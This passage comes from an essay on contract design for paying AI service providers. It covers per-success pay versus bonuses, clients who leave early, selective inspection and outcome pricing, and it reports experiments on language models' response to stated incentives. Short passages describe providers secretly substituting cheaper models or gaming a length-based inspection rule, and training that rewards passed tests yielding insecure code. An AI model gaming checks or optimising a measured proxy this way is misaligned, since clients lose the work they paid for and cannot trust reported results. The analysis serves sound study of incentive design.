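The number of checks, n, does not affect any of these figures, because the provider's expected pay for each choice of model and tokens is the same whether it is tested on ten questions or 10,000. The 1/n theorems describe how a risk premium shrinks as n grows, and there is no risk premium here. Cheaper computation does help, because it lowers τ.

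In the Llama example, the first-best surplus is 61.7. At the switching share, the client gets 44.6, the provider gets 14.0, and 3.1 is lost. As in the sale of the widget, the provider could keep the full value of its work and pay the client 61.7 in advance. Sreenivas and Larson exclude this solution because limited liability rules out the advance payment.

A target could also close the gap in this example. The client could pay just over 16, the cost of 800 tokens on the larger model, for 78% accuracy and nothing for less. The smaller model could never reach the target, and the client would keep almost all of the 61.7. This contract would work better with more checks, because a provider tested on only a few questions might miss the target by bad luck. But the client would need to know the provider's costs and the quality curve.

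### Paying per success or for the whole record

*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) gives a more realistic example with coding agents. On the public leaderboard it uses, Claude Opus 4.1 solves 61% of tasks at a cost of 27.03 each, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solves 50% at a cost of 8.05. Suppose a client wants Opus to attempt 100 tasks and payments cannot be negative.

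- If the client pays per success, the price must be at least (27.03 − 8.05)/(0.61 − 0.50), or about 173, to make Opus worthwhile. The average payment is then 105 per attempted task, nearly four times what Opus costs to run.
- The client could instead pay a bonus of about 3,540 for at least 58 successes. The provider would earn it 76% of the time with Opus and 7% of the time with Sonnet. The average payment is about 27 per task, just enough to cover the cost of Opus.

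The payment per success is high because Sonnet would also earn it half the time. Additional checks do not remove this information rent from linear pay.

Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen prove that the best contract is a scaled version of the best statistical test for distinguishing the model the client wants from the cheaper ones. This holds even when the client knows only an upper limit on what the provider could save by cheating. In their experiments, not knowing the exact costs made the contracts only slightly more expensive. For coding tasks with a pass-or-fail check, the price depended on the models' relative success rates, not on how hard the tasks were. For conversations scored by another language model, the best contract in which pay never falls as quality rises paid nothing for a poor answer, a standard amount for most answers and extra for an exceptional one.

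Linear pay costs the client nothing extra if the better model is also cheaper per success. Suppose Sonnet solved only 5% of the tasks. The client could then pay 44.3 per success, which just covers the cost of Opus, and the provider would lose money by using Sonnet. In general, let the better model have success rate p and cost c_H, and the cheaper model have success rate q and cost c_L. A price per success that just covers the better model's cost is enough if p/q is at least c_H/c_L. On the actual leaderboard, p/q is 1.22 and c_H/c_L is 3.36, so the condition is far from met.

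### Clients who can leave at any time

Many clients can cancel a service whenever they like, and Velasevic and colleagues show that this can make both kinds of contract fail. If a client needs one success and leaves after getting it, a provider paid per success receives exactly one payment whichever model it uses. The provider expects to spend 44.3 to get that success with Opus and 16.1 with Sonnet, so it uses Sonnet no matter how high the price is.

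A payment for a perfect record fails for the opposite reason. If the client leaves after the first failure, the record always includes a failure, so the provider earns nothing whichever model it uses.

Velasevic and colleagues look for the contract with the smallest maximum payment among those that work for every exit rule in a given class. It pays a fixed sum if the record when the client leaves is at least as likely under the better model as under the cheaper one. For Opus and Sonnet, this means a success rate of at least 55.6%. The sum must be large enough for the exit rule that requires the largest payment. A payment of 173 would be enough if the client always left after one task, but at least 256 is needed if the client leaves after the first success.

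The contract ensures that the better model earns the provider more than the cheaper one, but not that either is profitable. A provider that expected a long relationship might therefore demand higher pay. The theory also compares only two ways of routing tasks. A contract designed to deter the use of one cheaper Claude model also deterred the use of the other Claude models on the leaderboard, but the researchers found that it could fail to deter the use of models with other combinations of cost and success rate.

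The same comparison of costs per success determines when linear pay is safe from early exits. If the better model costs less per success, a price per success can let the provider break even on each task with that model and lose money on each task with the other. The client's exit rule then doesn't matter, as long as success rates stay the same from task to task. A price per success also needs no agreed end date, so it suits open-ended services in these cases.

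### When checking costs money

Tests and human reviews can cost more than the AI's answer. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) study a client who sees a rough signal of quality and then decides whether to pay for a closer inspection.

In one experiment, the provider chooses among three OpenAI models, of which GPT-4o is the most expensive. The rough signal is whether an answer is longer than 250 characters, and the inspection compares the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Under the best contract, the client inspects only short answers, paying $0.47 for a short answer that beats GPT-4 Turbo's and $0.03 for any long answer. This leads the provider to choose GPT-4o and leaves the client with an average of $1.00 per answer, 14% more than the best contract without selective inspection. These amounts depend on the assumption that a winning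 answer is worth $2 to the client.

In a second experiment, the client runs two tests on a coding agent's work and can pay for eight more. If the extra tests are cheap, the client runs them after the work passes both of the first two. If they cost more, the client runs them only after the work fails both. If they are even more expensive, the client never runs them.

Costly inspection can also remove the usual guarantee that a linear contract earns the client some fraction of the first-best. Suppose good work is worth 2 to the client and costs the provider 1, while bad work is worth nothing and costs nothing. If the client must pay 1 to tell them apart, the costs of inducing good work and inspecting it use up the work's entire value. A contract that pays a share of the outcome has the same problem, because someone must inspect the work to learn the outcome.

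Random checks reduce this cost. If the provider is risk-neutral, the client can check a tenth of the answers and pay ten times as much for each success without changing the incentives. In theory, the client could check so rarely that inspection cost almost nothing, but Saig and colleagues regard this as impractical because it leads to enormous payments with tiny probabilities, much like Mirrlees's penalties. Moderate random checking is more realistic, and linear pay makes it simple to administer.

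### Prices per outcome

Some companies already promote payment for results. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe guidance on pricing AI agents in which Amazon suggests that a recruitment service charge $X for each successfully screened candidate and $Y for each hire. With 40 successful screenings and two hires, the client would pay 40X + 2Y dollars.

This contract is linear in the broader sense that it includes a separate payment for each signal, but it does not give the provider a constant share of the value of its work. The provider earns the same $Y for an excellent hire as for a barely adequate one.

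Whether such prices spread depends partly on who sets them. In most of the theory, the client designs the contract, but Artola Velasco and colleagues note that AI providers usually set prices themselves. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect token billing to continue if providers compete mainly on performance. If a few providers dominate, only large clients may be able to negotiate payment for results.

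### Do the assumptions fit AI providers?

The theorems about n measurements assume that the agent dislikes risk, but a large provider has less reason to worry about one client's results than a worker has to worry about a pay cheque. At a price of 173 per success, revenue from 100 coding tasks averages about 10,500 with a standard deviation of 840, or 8%. Across 1,000 similar clients whose results are independent, the standard deviation falls to 0.25% of total revenue. A faulty update that affects every client at once would not average out, and a small firm with a few large contracts might still demand a risk premium. For many providers, though, the floor on pay is a more important obstacle than risk aversion. A large provider could afford a deposit or a fine, so that floor comes more from bargaining and custom than from limited wealth.

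Effort is partly discrete and partly continuous. If a provider replaces Opus with Sonnet on every task, the difference in success rates is as large as its standard error after only about 20 tasks. But the provider can also send just 1% of requests to Sonnet, which takes about 200,000 tasks to detect equally well. Small substitutions like this can become profitable if the pass mark is too lenient. For example, if the bonus required 56 successes instead of 58, with the amount adjusted to cover the cost of Opus, the provider would do slightly better by giving about a tenth of the tasks to Sonnet. The provider can also vary the number of tokens almost continuously, so the theorem in favour of a lenient bonus applies only to large, discrete cuts in effort.

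Checks may also share errors. A language model that grades 1,000 answers may miss the same kind of error every time, and different kinds of checks may miss the same errors too. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) gives a formula for the chance that at least one of several independent checks catches a false claim. Three such checks that each catch 60% of false claims would together catch 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If all three miss the same claims, they catch only 60%.

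The assumption that the measure reflects what the client wants may be the weakest. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. Suppose a provider spends ten units of computation on each coding task for a flat fee and doesn't mind how it divides them. The client asks it to spend five on passing tests and five on looking for security flaws. Even a small bonus for passing tests gives the provider a reason to move all ten to the tests. If security matters enough, the flat fee is better, and neither running more tests nor splitting the bonus into a payment per test helps.

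The contract that inspects short answers has a similar weakness. It treats answer length as a fixed feature of each model, but a provider could qualify for the larger payment more often by telling any model to keep its answers under 250 characters.

### Do language models respond to pay?

The discussion so far assumes that the agent is a firm that wants money. A few experiments test whether language models themselves respond to incentives described in a prompt.

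Su ran 60 tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or answering questions about documents, under four conditions. In two of them, the prompt said that the model's bonus and continued employment depended on success. With the model and its computation fixed, the success rate was 87% with this wording and 90% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.62). In the other comparison, Su gave the more valuable tasks to a stronger model that could reason for longer, and allowed a retry after a failure. Success rose from 90% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost.

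The null result for the bonus is weak evidence. Three of the four kinds of task had a 100% success rate in every condition, so a bonus could have made a difference only on the 15 scheduling tasks. The bonus was also imaginary because, as Su writes, "we cannot pay a language model".

Models can respond more clearly when a prompt states the payoffs as numbers. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a game in which a model can either earn 0.35 points or give up k points to discover a danger that threatens another agent. Discovering the danger earns the team 1 point, and the model receives a share β of it. A model that maximizes only its own score should help when β is above 0.35 + k, which is 0.45 if k is 0.1.

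GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched at shares close to those predicted, with average errors of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024 respectively across nine costs. Claude Fable 5 helped in 98% of the cases where doing so lowered its own score, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In its written explanations, it sometimes gave priority to protecting the other agent. A higher share did little to change Fable's behaviour because it was already helping.

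Sreenivas and Larson also replaced their bandit algorithm with language models and told them to maximise profit. All three models chose the larger Llama model more often as the share rose, but spent fewer tokens than the formula gives. In both this experiment and Malenfant's, the instructions included the payoffs, so the results may show how well models follow a stated goal rather than whether the reward motivates them.

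Paying a provider can improve the work even if the model has no information about the price. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen admit that treating AI agents as if they want money partly conflates them with their providers. They discuss a decline in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two design changes: the model now set its own thinking time, and the default effort level was medium. People at Anthropic made those choices, and paying the company for results would give them a reason to choose differently.

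Training shapes the model more directly, but a training reward is a number the developer uses to adjust the model, not a wage. The model cannot refuse the work, and the developer does not have to pay it extra for bearing risk. The IR constraint, the risk premium and the information rent therefore have no direct counterpart in training, and neither do the theorems about how fast second-best contracts approach the first-best. The problem of neglected tasks still applies, because training that rewards only passed tests can also produce code that passes tests but has security flaws.
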